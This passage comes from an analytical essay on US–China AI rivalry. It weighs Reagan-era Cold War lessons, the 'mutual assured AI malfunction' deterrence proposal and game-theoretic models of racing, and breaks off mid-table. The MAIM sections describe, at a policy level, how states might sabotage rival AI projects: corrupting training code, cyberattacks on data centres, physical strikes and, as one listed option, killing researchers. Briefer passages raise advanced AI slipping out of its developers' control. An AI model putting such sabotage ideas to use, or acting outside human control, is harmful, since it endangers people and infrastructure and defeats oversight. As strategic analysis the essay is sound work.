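Podvig concludes that SDI mostly hindered arms control. He argues that if Moscow's main goal had been to limit SDI, Soviet negotiators would have offered more on missiles when talks resumed in 1985, but their positions hardly changed. Defenders of SDI can point to the large offers Gorbachev made at Reykjavik to get limits on it, and Podvig acknowledges that the summits can support either side. But Reagan never traded SDI away, so it did not work as a bargaining chip, and the INF Treaty came after Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits on SDI.

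In AI, too, a rival could avoid matching the leader's spending, for example by copying its models or disrupting its data centres. An American push could also help Chinese companies and officials who want more money for AI, just as SDI helped Soviet weapons designers even though their own experts doubted SDI would work.

### What ended the Cold War

By the end of 1991, communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union had broken up. Allen and a former aide to Reagan's CIA director, who both helped carry out Reagan's policy, consider his leadership the essential factor. The aide makes this case in The Cipher Brief's *Reagan Did Win the Cold War*, a reply to the historian Max Boot, who calls this belief a myth.

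The historian William Inboden makes a more careful case for Reagan in *The Peacemaker*. He argues that Reagan used military, economic and ideological pressure to weaken the Soviet system and encourage the rise of a reformer, and then negotiated with that reformer. Inboden calls the aim a "negotiated surrender". In an interview with the Hoover Institution, he agreed that Reagan's strategic vision was radical for its time. Citing him only for the pressure leaves out the diplomacy, which is also essential to his argument.

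Other historians give more credit to Gorbachev and to Soviet decline. The Soviet economy was growing very slowly, and the price of oil, a major export, roughly halved in 1986. Gorbachev chose to cut military commitments, withdraw from Afghanistan and let Eastern European governments fall, when a different leader might have sent in troops. The State Department historian James Graham Wilson argues in *The Triumph of Improvisation* that Gorbachev, Reagan and their advisers mostly adapted to events rather than following a grand strategy.

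Beth Fischer argues in *The Reagan Reversal* that Reagan became conciliatory in January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took office. She thinks he had become afraid of an accidental nuclear war, partly because of Able Archer. If she is right, he was not responding to Soviet concessions that pressure had already produced.

In *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018), Melvyn Leffler takes a position between these camps. He argues that Reagan helped to win the Cold War by trying to end it, and that Reagan's empathy and willingness to learn mattered more than his military buildup. Leffler also casts some doubt on the idea of a master plan. Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia who worked on Reagan's staff, remembered that Reagan sometimes seemed lost at National Security Council meetings. Late in Reagan's presidency, his CIA director and his national security adviser admitted to each other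 that they could not tell what he thought of their advice.

The timing suggests that pressure was not enough. Reagan applied it from 1981, but Soviet leaders gave up very little for four years and made the large concessions only after Gorbachev took power in 1985. American intelligence estimates also showed no great surge in Soviet military spending in the early 1980s, so trying to keep up with Reagan probably did not ruin the Soviet economy. Defence was still a heavy burden, and Gorbachev wanted to reduce it, so the American buildup probably gave him another reason to negotiate.

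It is harder to show that pressure put Gorbachev in power. Three elderly leaders had died in 28 months, and he was 54. His colleagues wanted someone energetic who could fix the economy, and few expected him to transform the political system. Unless a similar figure comes to power in Beijing, pressure on China could lead to something more like the tensions of 1983 than the arms control agreement of 1987. Inside Story similarly warns that crediting Reagan with the Soviet collapse creates "dangerous and unrealistic expectations" about China.

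### Comparing the two rivals

Even if Reagan's pressure did win the Cold War, it would not necessarily work against China. The main differences are large.

| Feature | Soviet Union in the 1980s | China and AI in the 2020s |
|---|---|---|
| Economy compared with America's | Roughly half as large | About two-thirds as large at market exchange rates, or 30% larger after adjusting for prices |
| Share of output spent on defence | 12–17% | About 1.7% by a common outside estimate |
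| Goods trade with the United States | Under $3 billion in 1985 | $582 billion in 2024 |
| Main developers of the technology | Governments and their contractors | Private companies |
| What inspectors could count | Missiles, launchers and factories | Chips and data centres, but not copies of a model |
| An example of copying speed | Seven or eight years for an IBM computer family | Four months for an early reasoning model |

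Judging by the first two rows, the United States is very unlikely to be able to exhaust China. When America spent another 1% of its output on weapons in the 1980s, the Soviet Union had to spend another 2% of its output to match it. To match the same increase today, China would need to spend between 0.8 and 1.6%, depending on how one measures its economy. China could double its defence spending and still devote a smaller share of output to it than the United States did at the 1979 low. David Feith writes in *A New Cold War in an Age of Doubt* that China can now generate about 2.5 times as much electricity as the United States, compared with about a third as much in 1999. America led the Soviet Union in industry and technology throughout the Cold War. It now leads China in chips and frontier models but trails it in much of manufacturing.

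The United States and the Soviet Union traded so little that either could cut off trade without much economic harm. The Soviet Union accounted for about half a percent of American goods trade in 1985, compared with about 11% for China in 2024. Reagan's officials wanted trade with Moscow only if it did not create "Western dependence". American trade with China already fails that test, since Feith estimates that the United States depends on China for more than 85% of its active drug ingredients and more than 80% of its rare earths. Michael Sobolik complains in *Thinking Too Small* that in 2025 the Trump administration promised not to restrict Chinese students' visas to secure six months of rare earth exports. The Soviet Union never had comparable leverage over Reagan. Trade also gives Washington leverage over Beijing, so either side can make more powerful threats but would hurt itself more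 by carrying them out.

Reagan's government paid for the weapons it was competing with, so it could cancel them or trade them away. The Pentagon spent about $37 billion on research and development in 1987, roughly $100 billion in today's money. American technology companies now plan to spend about five times that much each year on AI, mostly to make a profit. Investors therefore pay for most of the development, which is an advantage Reagan did not have. But a president who promised Beijing to limit frontier AI would need laws or agreements to bind those companies. China's government has more power over its companies, though it too relies on them for most of the technology.

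Hitchen argues that Reagan's success depended on industrial policy as well as private companies, a fact that many conservatives forget. When Japanese companies threatened American chipmakers, the Pentagon's research agency began a $1 billion program in advanced computing, and in 1987 the government helped found Sematech, a research consortium of chip companies. Hitchen wants similar partnerships against China. Andreessen also wants government and companies to work together, so the comparison with the 1980s supports him on this point.

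Inspectors checking compliance with the INF Treaty looked for objects several metres long. At Votkinsk they measured the containers leaving the factory and could look inside some, because parts of a permitted missile closely resembled those of a banned one. The United States and China could use similar methods to count AI chips, but a model's weights fit on a few disks, and anyone who has them can copy them perfectly. A banned model is also hard to define, because developers can make an existing model more capable without changing anything an inspector would see from outside.

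Rivals can also copy AI software much faster than the Soviets could copy computers. IBM announced its System/360 computers in 1964, and Soviet engineers did not produce their copies until the early 1970s. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason step by step, in September 2024. The following January, DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on many mathematics and programming tests. CoCom could preserve an advantage for years because the Soviets had to learn how to manufacture whatever they copied. A lead in AI software is much shorter, although controls on chips may still limit how many people can use the copies.

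Reagan's missiles also could not develop aims of their own. Building more of them could make a war worse or more likely, but they remained under human control. If loss of control is a real danger with advanced AI, a country can harm itself by building it faster, even when its rival does nothing. Someone who agrees with Andreessen that AI always stays under its owners' control will not see this as a difference between AI and missiles.

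### What winning would mean

In 1983 success meant a Soviet Union that expanded less, spent less on weapons and perhaps became freer. None of this had a deadline, so the United States could wait decades for Soviet leaders to change, as long as it deterred an attack. When the Soviet Union collapsed, its tens of thousands of nuclear warheads remained, so even then the United States could not dictate terms to Moscow.

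Advocates of racing to AGI often have a faster and more final outcome in mind than Reagan's strategy offers. If the first country to build AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage, the contest could end within a few years, and a strategy that waits for better leadership in Beijing would be too slow. If AI improves gradually, patience makes more sense and there is less need to hurry. Reagan's long strategy is therefore hard to use as an argument for racing.

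Feith prefers modest goals for competition with China. He wants to deter an attack on Taiwan, keep China from dominating strategic industries and reduce American dependence on Chinese supplies. He praises the first Trump administration's 2020 strategy for aiming to defend American interests without trying to transform China. Sobolik wants a "protracted cold war" that exploits the Communist Party's weaknesses. Both want a tougher policy, but only Feith's goals make clear when the United States would have succeeded.

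Several parts of Reagan's approach carry over fairly well, though outspending the rival until its system fails does not. Military strength can deter an attack on Taiwan for the same reasons that it deterred one on West Germany. Controls on technology work best when allies apply them together, as Reagan learned from the pipeline dispute. This may be easier for advanced chips than it was for gas equipment, because only a few companies, mostly in countries friendly to the United States, make the most important tools. Threats are also more useful when the rival knows what it would gain by restraint. The war scare is a good reason to find out how the other side understands American actions.

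### Outcompete the rival, or build strength to negotiate

People draw two main lessons from the Reagan years. One is that a free society should use its economic and technological strengths to get so far ahead that its rival gives up. The early buildup, SDI and the 1977 remark fit this lesson. The other is that a country should build strength so that it can negotiate well, and then negotiate when the rival is ready. The text of NSDD 75, the January 1984 speech and the INF Treaty fit that one.

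Both lessons lead to many of the same policies at first, including military spending and technology controls, but they differ on the purpose of strength. Under the second lesson, a lead is valuable partly because the country ahead can offer to slow down or accept limits. A government that follows only the first lesson has no reason to make that offer while it is ahead, and if it falls behind, it may be too late.

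A defender of the first lesson can answer that Reagan refused to give up SDI and still got a treaty, and that negotiating with a government that will not keep its word is pointless. NSDD 75 itself warns against yielding to pressure to "take the first step". But Reagan kept talking to a government he distrusted, and dealt with the distrust by insisting on inspections.

Andreessen's plan uses the first lesson, since its goal is Western dominance of AI. He doesn't propose talks with Beijing or say what China could gain by holding back. His plan is much closer to what Reagan told Allen in 1977 than to what Reagan did as president.

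## Deterrence between rival AI programs

A country that seeks dominance tries to take away its rival's ability to hurt it, while mutual deterrence depends on both sides keeping that ability. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this mutual vulnerability in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Each agreed to defend no more than two small areas against missiles, which left most of its cities exposed. The treaty avoided a security dilemma over missile shields, which the US Strategic Defense Initiative later revived.

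"We win, they lose" is therefore a slogan for dominance. A dominant United States would deter China very effectively while facing no deterrent itself. Chinese leaders would have to trust in American goodwill, so they would have a strong reason to stop such a lead from forming. A more cautious American government might want only enough of a lead to deter an invasion of Taiwan, without trying to neutralize China's nuclear forces. Chinese officials might not be able to tell this form of deterrence from the early stages of a bid for dominance.

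### What deterrence needs

The economist Thomas Schelling, who shaped much of American thinking about nuclear strategy, pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a deterrent threat has to contain a promise. A guard who threatens to shoot an intruder for taking another step also promises not to shoot if the intruder stands still. If the intruder expects to be shot either way, he has no reason to stop. Schelling's account implies four conditions for deterrence to work. The rival must know which act the threat covers, and the threatening state must be able to detect that act. The rival must also believe that the state can and will carry out the threat, and that holding back will keep the rival safe.

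*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a similar checklist. It leaves out the promise but adds that the threatened harm must outweigh the rival's gain, and that the rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the line. Abecassis uses Taiwan as an example, and American policy there meets Schelling's conditions fairly well. An invasion is a recognizable act, and China could hardly hide the ships and troops it would need. Washington deliberately leaves open whether it would fight, but Beijing can't rule it out. Washington also says it does not support Taiwanese independence, so China does not expect to lose the island permanently by waiting.

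Threats do not work on every rival. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that threats restrain a state that wants to expand, while concessions encourage it. A state that mainly fears for its own safety reacts in the opposite way, because threats confirm its fears. British and French concessions in 1938 only encouraged Hitler. In 1914, on a common reading, several governments mobilized largely out of fear, and each mistook the others' precautions for preparations to attack.

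China may be both a rival that threats can restrain and one that they can provoke. It openly claims Taiwan, so a credible threat of resistance there may well restrain it. But its government does not seem to be racing to AGI, and threats against its AI companies could persuade it to start.

It also matters whether a threat is meant to stop a rival from using AI or from building it. States already try to deter attacks such as a cyberattack that blacks out a city, which happens at a specific time and has victims. Building a superintelligence, by contrast, takes a long time and happens in ordinary-looking data centres, and much of the work looks the same as developing a better commercial product.

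### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known plan for deterring the development of superintelligence is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper he wrote with Alexandr Wang and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Less than two months earlier, Wang had argued in an advertisement that America must win the AI war.

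In this argument, a state that built a superintelligence and kept control of it could threaten the survival of every other state, and the system itself could do so if the state lost control. Rivals would therefore have reason to sabotage the project before its developers finished. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this is already close to how the great powers will behave. They want governments to turn it into a stable arrangement in which each knows that the others can disable its most dangerous projects.

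A state would begin by spying on its rival's laboratories. It could then covertly damage training runs, for example by corrupting the code so that the model performs worse for no apparent reason. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply would come next, followed by physical strikes and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The state would escalate slowly to give the rival a chance to back down at each step. The policy researcher Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, lists some grimmer options, such as killing leading AI researchers or exploding a nuclear weapon high above the United States to destroy electronics across the country.

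*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that such attacks would work. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips in data centres that are too large and hot to hide easily underground. Most laboratories have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a developer would rather spend on better AI.

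Several further steps are supposed to stop deterrence from turning into open conflict. Governments would tell each other which AI projects they consider intolerable, and keep discussing this as the technology changes. They would avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that a rival took it for a bid for dominance. They could build data centres in remote places, so that a strike would kill fewer people. Eventually they would let each other check where chips are and inspect data centres, perhaps with AI doing some of this work.

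The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a state attacks first instead of retaliating, to stop a project that has not yet harmed anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja say this openly, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND had criticized the threat of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description better fits the pursuit of total dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defence. Their reply is reasonable if the target is a bid for dominance, but an American company would call the same training run its next product, and China would have to decide whether to believe it.

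### When a state would attack

A simple calculation shows what that decision depends on. Let p be the chance that the rival's project would bring it dominance, and r the chance that sabotage would prevent this. D is the loss the state would suffer under a dominant rival, and C is the cost of attacking, including the expected cost of retaliation. The state gains by attacking if

p × r × D > C.

Suppose p is 0.1, D is 100 and C is 5. If sabotage has a 60% chance of working, attacking prevents an expected loss of 6 and causes a loss of 5, so the state attacks. If sabotage has a 40% chance of working, attacking prevents an expected loss of 4, so the state does not attack.

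A state can find the threshold only if it knows all four numbers. With r at 0.6, the state attacks once p rises above about 8%. Nobody can reliably tell a 5% chance from a 10% chance for something that has never happened, and analysts in the same ministry might put p anywhere between 2% and 20%. The country building the AI also has to guess what its rival believes. If it thinks p is 5% and assumes its rival agrees, it will expect no attack, even if the rival actually puts p at 10% and is about to launch one.

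A rival would estimate p partly from public evidence, such as Dario Amodei's statement, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". American talk of unchallenged dominance raises China's estimate, whatever the laboratories are doing, while Chinese scepticism about AGI lowers it. If Chinese leaders think that p is close to zero, they will not threaten data centres, and MAIM will not restrain the United States.

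The risk of nuclear war affects the result most. Suppose the attacker sees a 1% chance that its attack leads to a nuclear war, which it considers ten times as bad as living under a dominant rival. That raises the expected loss from attacking from 5 to 15. With p at 0.1, the attack is no longer worthwhile even if sabotage is certain to work. But if the rival's AI starts improving so quickly that p reaches 0.5, an attack with a 60% chance of success prevents an expected loss of 30, so the state has reason to accept the nuclear risk. Rendall and colleagues similarly expect a preventive attack to be most likely when a rival's leading AI systems are clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

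If the country with the AI project starts moving its computers underground, its rival may expect r to fall from 0.6 to 0.4 within a year. The rival, which could otherwise have waited, then has a reason to attack at once. This is one of the better arguments for MAIM's odd-sounding advice against hardening data centres.

### Whether states can agree on a line and see when a rival crosses it

Most critics start with the red line, the level of AI development that would provoke sabotage. A missile launch is unmistakable, but Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI improves in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. They call this salami slicing, because the developer gains the full capability a little at a time.

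Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at what he calls an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. In the MIRI essay, Abecassis objects that this is very late, because by then the rival already has everything it needs to move quickly towards superintelligence, and the recursion might be over before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections say the recursion would take months to years. They add that if it turned out to be faster, inspections could help states agree on earlier lines.

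An earlier line also has problems. Developers can't fully predict what a new model will be able to do, and they often make it more capable after its main training. A model that is good at programming in general is also likely to be good at AI research, so a ban on systems capable of automated research might have to cover the best commercial coding tools. It has also become harder to detect when the line is crossed since Hendrycks proposed it. By 2026 AI was writing much of the code at the leading laboratories, so an outside observer would have to work out how many of the other decisions people still made. Abecassis would prefer to restrict something much easier to monitor, such as the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, even though this would delay some of AI's benefits.

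Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Similarly, Delaney argues that Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but would probably be more aggressive if it knew that nobody would shoot.

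These examples show that vague threats can work, but AI is a harder case. Russia gives up little by keeping its aircraft out of NATO airspace. An AI company has to keep improving its models to stay in business, so it gets closer to the red line every month even if nobody intends to cross it.

Even a clear line is of little use if a rival can't see when a country crosses it. Satellites can photograph a data centre but not what its computers are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) and Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* criticize the assumption that great powers will know how close their competitors are to superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors hoped the threat of sabotage would make states open their projects to inspection. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state would need inspections to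 know when to carry out the threat meant to secure them. It could threaten something else until the rival agreed to inspections, but that would be closer to blackmail than to deterrence.

Hendrycks and Khoja's broadest reply is that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. MAIM did not create these problems, but a policy of attacking suspicious projects does make mistakes more harmful. A government that wrongly believes its rival is close to superintelligence may waste money on a race of its own, but under MAIM it may bomb a data centre that was running a chatbot.

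### Whether sabotage would work

The threat is only credible if sabotage can stop a project, and Abecassis doubts it can. Developers watch their training runs closely, so they would probably notice interference and go back to an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian equipment for enriching uranium, probably reached only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. AI developers spread their work across different hardware in different places, and an operator who noticed an attack could turn off the power. Abecassis has also watched tabletop exercises in which players act as governments. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued more slowly. He admits the sample is small.

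Wildeford and Delaney add that a country could train its models across many smaller sites, or put its data centres underground. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would be slow and expensive, which would itself hold back the country's AI. For now they seem to be right about the largest clusters. Their argument will weaken if developers learn to train frontier models efficiently across distant sites.

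Iran provided some real evidence in March 2026, while the United States and Israel were bombing it. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates directly and damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud service in the Emirates has three zones so that it can survive the loss of one, but the drones knocked out two. Several large banks and a delivery company reported disruptions. Amazon said, in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra*, that water used to put out the fires caused some of the damage. In September, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that Amazon's data centres in both countries were still offline.

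A few drones can therefore disable a data centre for half a year, which supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that the buildings are vulnerable. But Amazon could tell its customers to move their work to other regions, and an AI company with several clusters might be able to shift its work between them. The attack is also weak evidence about whether a state would strike data centres in peacetime, since Iran was already at war and was not trying to stop an AI project.

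Other governments may draw a different conclusion from the Gulf strikes. In *When the Cloud Becomes a Target*, Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026) urge them to spread data centres over a wider area and protect them as critical infrastructure. This is sensible advice for a country that fears Iranian drones. But if the United States followed it, China would find it harder to stop an American AI project, which would weaken the mutual vulnerability that MAIM relies on.

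Even effective sabotage might not deter anyone. Rehman and his colleagues at RAND observe that a state that gives up its AI program under threat loses about as much as it would if a rival destroyed the program. Suppose sabotage has a 60% chance of working. A state that races anyway still has a 40% chance of reaching superintelligence, compared with none if it stops. If the program is all it stands to lose, it may as well race. The attacker could make racing worse than stopping by threatening other targets as well, but Abecassis warns that such punishment is much more likely to escalate than an attack limited to the project.

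Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a determined rival. If sabotage is most likely against fully automated research, developers have a reason to choose slower and safer methods. A rival that ignores repeated warnings also reveals its intentions. This is a good argument that threats could slow or redirect a project, but it is a more modest claim than deterrence, since the rival keeps building.

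### Whether a nuclear power would dare

Sabotage could also be too dangerous to threaten convincingly. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and American leaders who expected this would not take Chinese threats of sabotage seriously. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same policy as proof that vague threats work. If the policy deters attacks on the power grid, it may also deter the cyberattacks that MAIM relies on.

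Covert sabotage is less likely to provoke retaliation, because the victim may not know whom to blame. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on the victim knowing. Companies may be discouraged simply because they expect someone to wreck their project. But the lower steps of the escalation ladder are also meant as warnings that the rival has gone too far. If American engineers blame a failed training run on bad code, they will not learn that China objects to it. A state that wants its warning understood has to give up much of its protection from blame.

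Data centres also serve many customers at once. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the site in Bahrain because it hosted work for the American military. Amazon would not comment, and a US Air Force contractor said classified work stays in the United States. An attacker who wants only to stop a training run might also damage systems that banks, hospitals or the military run in the same building. The victim would judge the attack by its losses, which could be far greater than the attacker intended.

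AI meets the last condition, that restraint will be safe, least well. The country that is behind wants to know that the leader would not use a superintelligence to overthrow its government. Delaney doubts that any promise made beforehand would bind a country that had become too strong for others to punish. He mentions the unusual possibility that American developers could train their AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor AI without the same rule, though he thinks the United States might not want to accept this constraint. The leader wants to know that if it slows down, its rival will not race ahead. Delaney thinks a Chinese government worried enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own AI. Neither promise would reassure Russia, which has little hope of competing in AI and may have more reason than China to sabotage the leaders.

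Delaney puts the chance that MAIM restrains the United States at about 25%. He gives a 70% chance that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months and, if they do, a 60% chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. These are one person's guesses, and a six-month delay is far short of lasting stability. A 25% chance is not small, but by his estimate failure is more likely, and it could start a war.

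A government that wants MAIM would adopt opposite policies from one that does not. Delaney suggests that a supporter might keep American laboratories below the highest level of security, so that China can see what they are doing and does not need to bomb them. That would also make it easier for China to steal their models. An opponent would harden the data centres and threaten severe retaliation for any attack.

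Some researchers at RAND would rather reduce the fear that makes sabotage attractive. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threatening preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient. They think that belief in an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage drives an all-out race. A country that expects to survive its rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack first. In the calculation above, resilience lowers D. If D falls from 100 to 80, a state that would have attacked with a 60% chance of success now holds back, because it would lose 5 by attacking and prevent an expected loss of only 4.8. But one side's resilience can worry the other, since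 a country that can withstand sabotage can also keep racing despite it.

### How a power shift could lead to war

A state may start a war it would rather avoid if it expects to be much weaker later. James Fearon explained in 1995 why bargaining may not prevent this. Suppose two countries are in dispute over something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war today, and a war would do 20 worth of damage to each. Fighting now is worth 30 to each country. If one of them expects to be so weak next year that it will get only 5, it does better to fight now. The rising country could offer it 35 to keep the peace, but nothing would make the rising country honor that offer once the balance has shifted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI makes preventive war most plausible in this situation, when the leader can't credibly promise not to use AGI for domination.

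There are good reasons to doubt that China or the United States would go this far. Rendall and colleagues note that superintelligence is still hypothetical and that leaders may dismiss it as science fiction until they see clear evidence. It is also hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless.

The United States faced a similar choice in 1963, when President Kennedy's officials considered attacking China's nuclear weapons program and sounded out Soviet leaders, who gave them no encouragement. President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb a month later. Unlike today, China could not then have retaliated against American cities. But a government might fear that a rival's superintelligence would end its independence, a threat that a few Chinese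 bombs did not pose to the United States. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis as proof that leaders will sometimes accept a risk of nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining an advantage.

A war might also begin over Taiwan. Its factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race raises the stakes in a dispute that could already lead to war. Each side might also be too confident of winning. If China had secretly broken into American military networks, it would expect to do well in a war, and the United States, unaware of the breach, might expect to do well too. China could not correct this mistake without revealing its access and losing it.

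### Automated warning and launch

AI could make such a crisis harder to stop. Missiles take about half an hour to fly between the United States and China, and less if a submarine fires them from nearby. In that time, officers have to detect the launch, decide whether it is real and reach someone who can order a response. Military AI speeds up both sides' operations, so they have less time to think and more reason to automate their warning systems, or even the decision to launch.

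The danger of relying on machines to detect and respond to an attack is older than modern AI. In September 1983, Soviet early-warning computers reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches. A system programmed to retaliate whenever its sensors reported missiles would have retaliated in response to this false alarm.

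A false alarm is much more dangerous in a crisis. Suppose a warning system always detects a real attack, and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. In quiet times, officers might put the chance of an attack on any given day at one in a million. If the alarm sounds, it has only about a 1% chance of being real. In a crisis, they might put the chance of an attack that day at 1%. They would then judge the same alarm about 99% likely to be real. They would be wrong if their rival did not intend to attack, but they would have no quick way to find out.

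Sabotage of AI projects could create this kind of crisis. If Chinese hackers cut the power to an American data centre and military communications failed at the same time, American officers might think a larger attack was starting. Fear that AI could help an enemy find submarines or disable launch systems would make them less willing to wait.

AI might also prevent some mistakes. A good system could compare data from several kinds of sensor within seconds, leaving officers more time to decide, and it would not panic. Rendall and colleagues accept that delegating decisions to AI could make those decisions more rational, but warn that AI which is very good at some tasks may miss things that people grasp intuitively, and that an enemy may be able to trick it. They cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who thinks that an AI programmed to treat both sides as rational actors might have made mistakes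 in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

People may also trust these systems too much. Several nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in control of launch decisions, but an officer with four minutes to decide and only an AI's summary to rely on may approve whatever the AI recommends.

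## Models of how racing affects safety

An AI race could end in disaster even if neither country attacked the other, because competition gives developers a reason to be careless. Suppose two laboratories are each a year away from a powerful system and would need three more months to test it properly. Both would rather test, but a laboratory that tests while its rival does not will probably finish second. If the rival's untested system then gets out of control, the careful laboratory suffers too, and its three-month delay will have protected nobody.

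Speed also leaves less time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Tests that reveal a dangerous system also become less useful, since they help only if the developer is willing to stop.

Economists and philosophers have built simple models to work out when this pressure is strong. The models are useful for finding which assumptions an argument for or against racing needs. They can't predict the chance of a real disaster, because the modelers choose most of the numbers in them.

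### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of this work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever safety levels the losers chose.

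A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, provided the victory is safe. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, which is roughly the position of an American who thinks Chinese dominance would be as bad as a catastrophe.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, each knows the other's capability, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose complete safety, the laggard could win with any safety level below 0.8. Winning at just under 0.8 would be worth almost 0.8 to the laggard, compared with 0.5 for letting the leader win safely. The laggard would therefore cut its precautions, the leader would cut its own in response, and so on until the leader's safety fell to 0.4. The laggard could then win only with a safety level below 0.2, so winning would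 be worth less than 0.2. Letting the leader win would be worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the laggard gives up and the leader wins with a 60% chance of disaster.

Both teams would have done better with complete safety. The leader would still have won, and its expected payoff would have been 1 instead of 0.4. The laggard's would have been 0.5 instead of 0.2. In general,

leader's safety = (leader's capability − runner-up's capability) / e,

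up to a maximum of 1. A lead as large as e therefore allows complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues average over all possible capabilities to find the chance of disaster. The table shows the safety level (again at most 1) that their formulas give for n teams, and the chance of disaster with two teams.

| What each team knows | Safety level | µ = 1, e = 1 | µ = 1, e = 0.5 | µ = 3, e = 1 | µ = 3, e = 0.5 |
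|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | µ / (en) | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | c / (en − e + 1) | 67% | 56% | 15% | 8% |
| Everyone's capability | winner's lead / e | 67% | 42% | 30% | 16% |

The first 67%, for example, is for the case where two teams each choose a safety level of c/2, half their own capability. The higher of two capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1 averages two-thirds, so the winner's safety averages one-third.

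### Enmity, information and the number of teams

Lower enmity never raises the risk in this model, and usually reduces it. A higher µ also helps, because a team then gains less by skipping precautions. A team can make up for even the largest gap in capability by giving up all its precautions when µ is 1, but often can't when µ is 3. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards kinds of AI where carelessness brings little advantage.

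More information often makes the race more dangerous. The risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, because a team that might be ahead has less reason to take risks. If teams do know their own capability, whether it is safer for them to know everyone else's too depends on the other conditions. With µ at 3, knowing everyone's capability roughly doubles the risk, because two strong teams may discover that they are nearly level. With µ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, it lowers the risk, because many teams discover that they are too far behind for risk-taking to be worthwhile.

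Adding teams raises the risk or leaves it unchanged when teams know no team's capability, not even their own, or when they know every team's. With µ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0% to 60% if they know none, and from 42% to 67% if they know all. When teams know only their own capability, adding teams can lower the risk. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, it falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams skimp on safety in that case, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

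These percentages are high partly because the model assumes that a developer who takes no precautions is certain to cause disaster. If alignment turns out to be easy, a careless developer might be fairly safe and a race would do much less damage. Andreessen's view of AI implies that the trade-off hardly exists, and the model does not test that view.

### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken

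A government may be deciding whether to race at all, rather than choosing a safety level. Its best choice then depends on how it ranks four outcomes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the prisoner's dilemma described earlier and change its payoffs in two steps. The table adds three variations. Each number is the payoff to one country, and only the order within a row matters.

| Game | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Best reply |
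|---|---|---|---|---|---|
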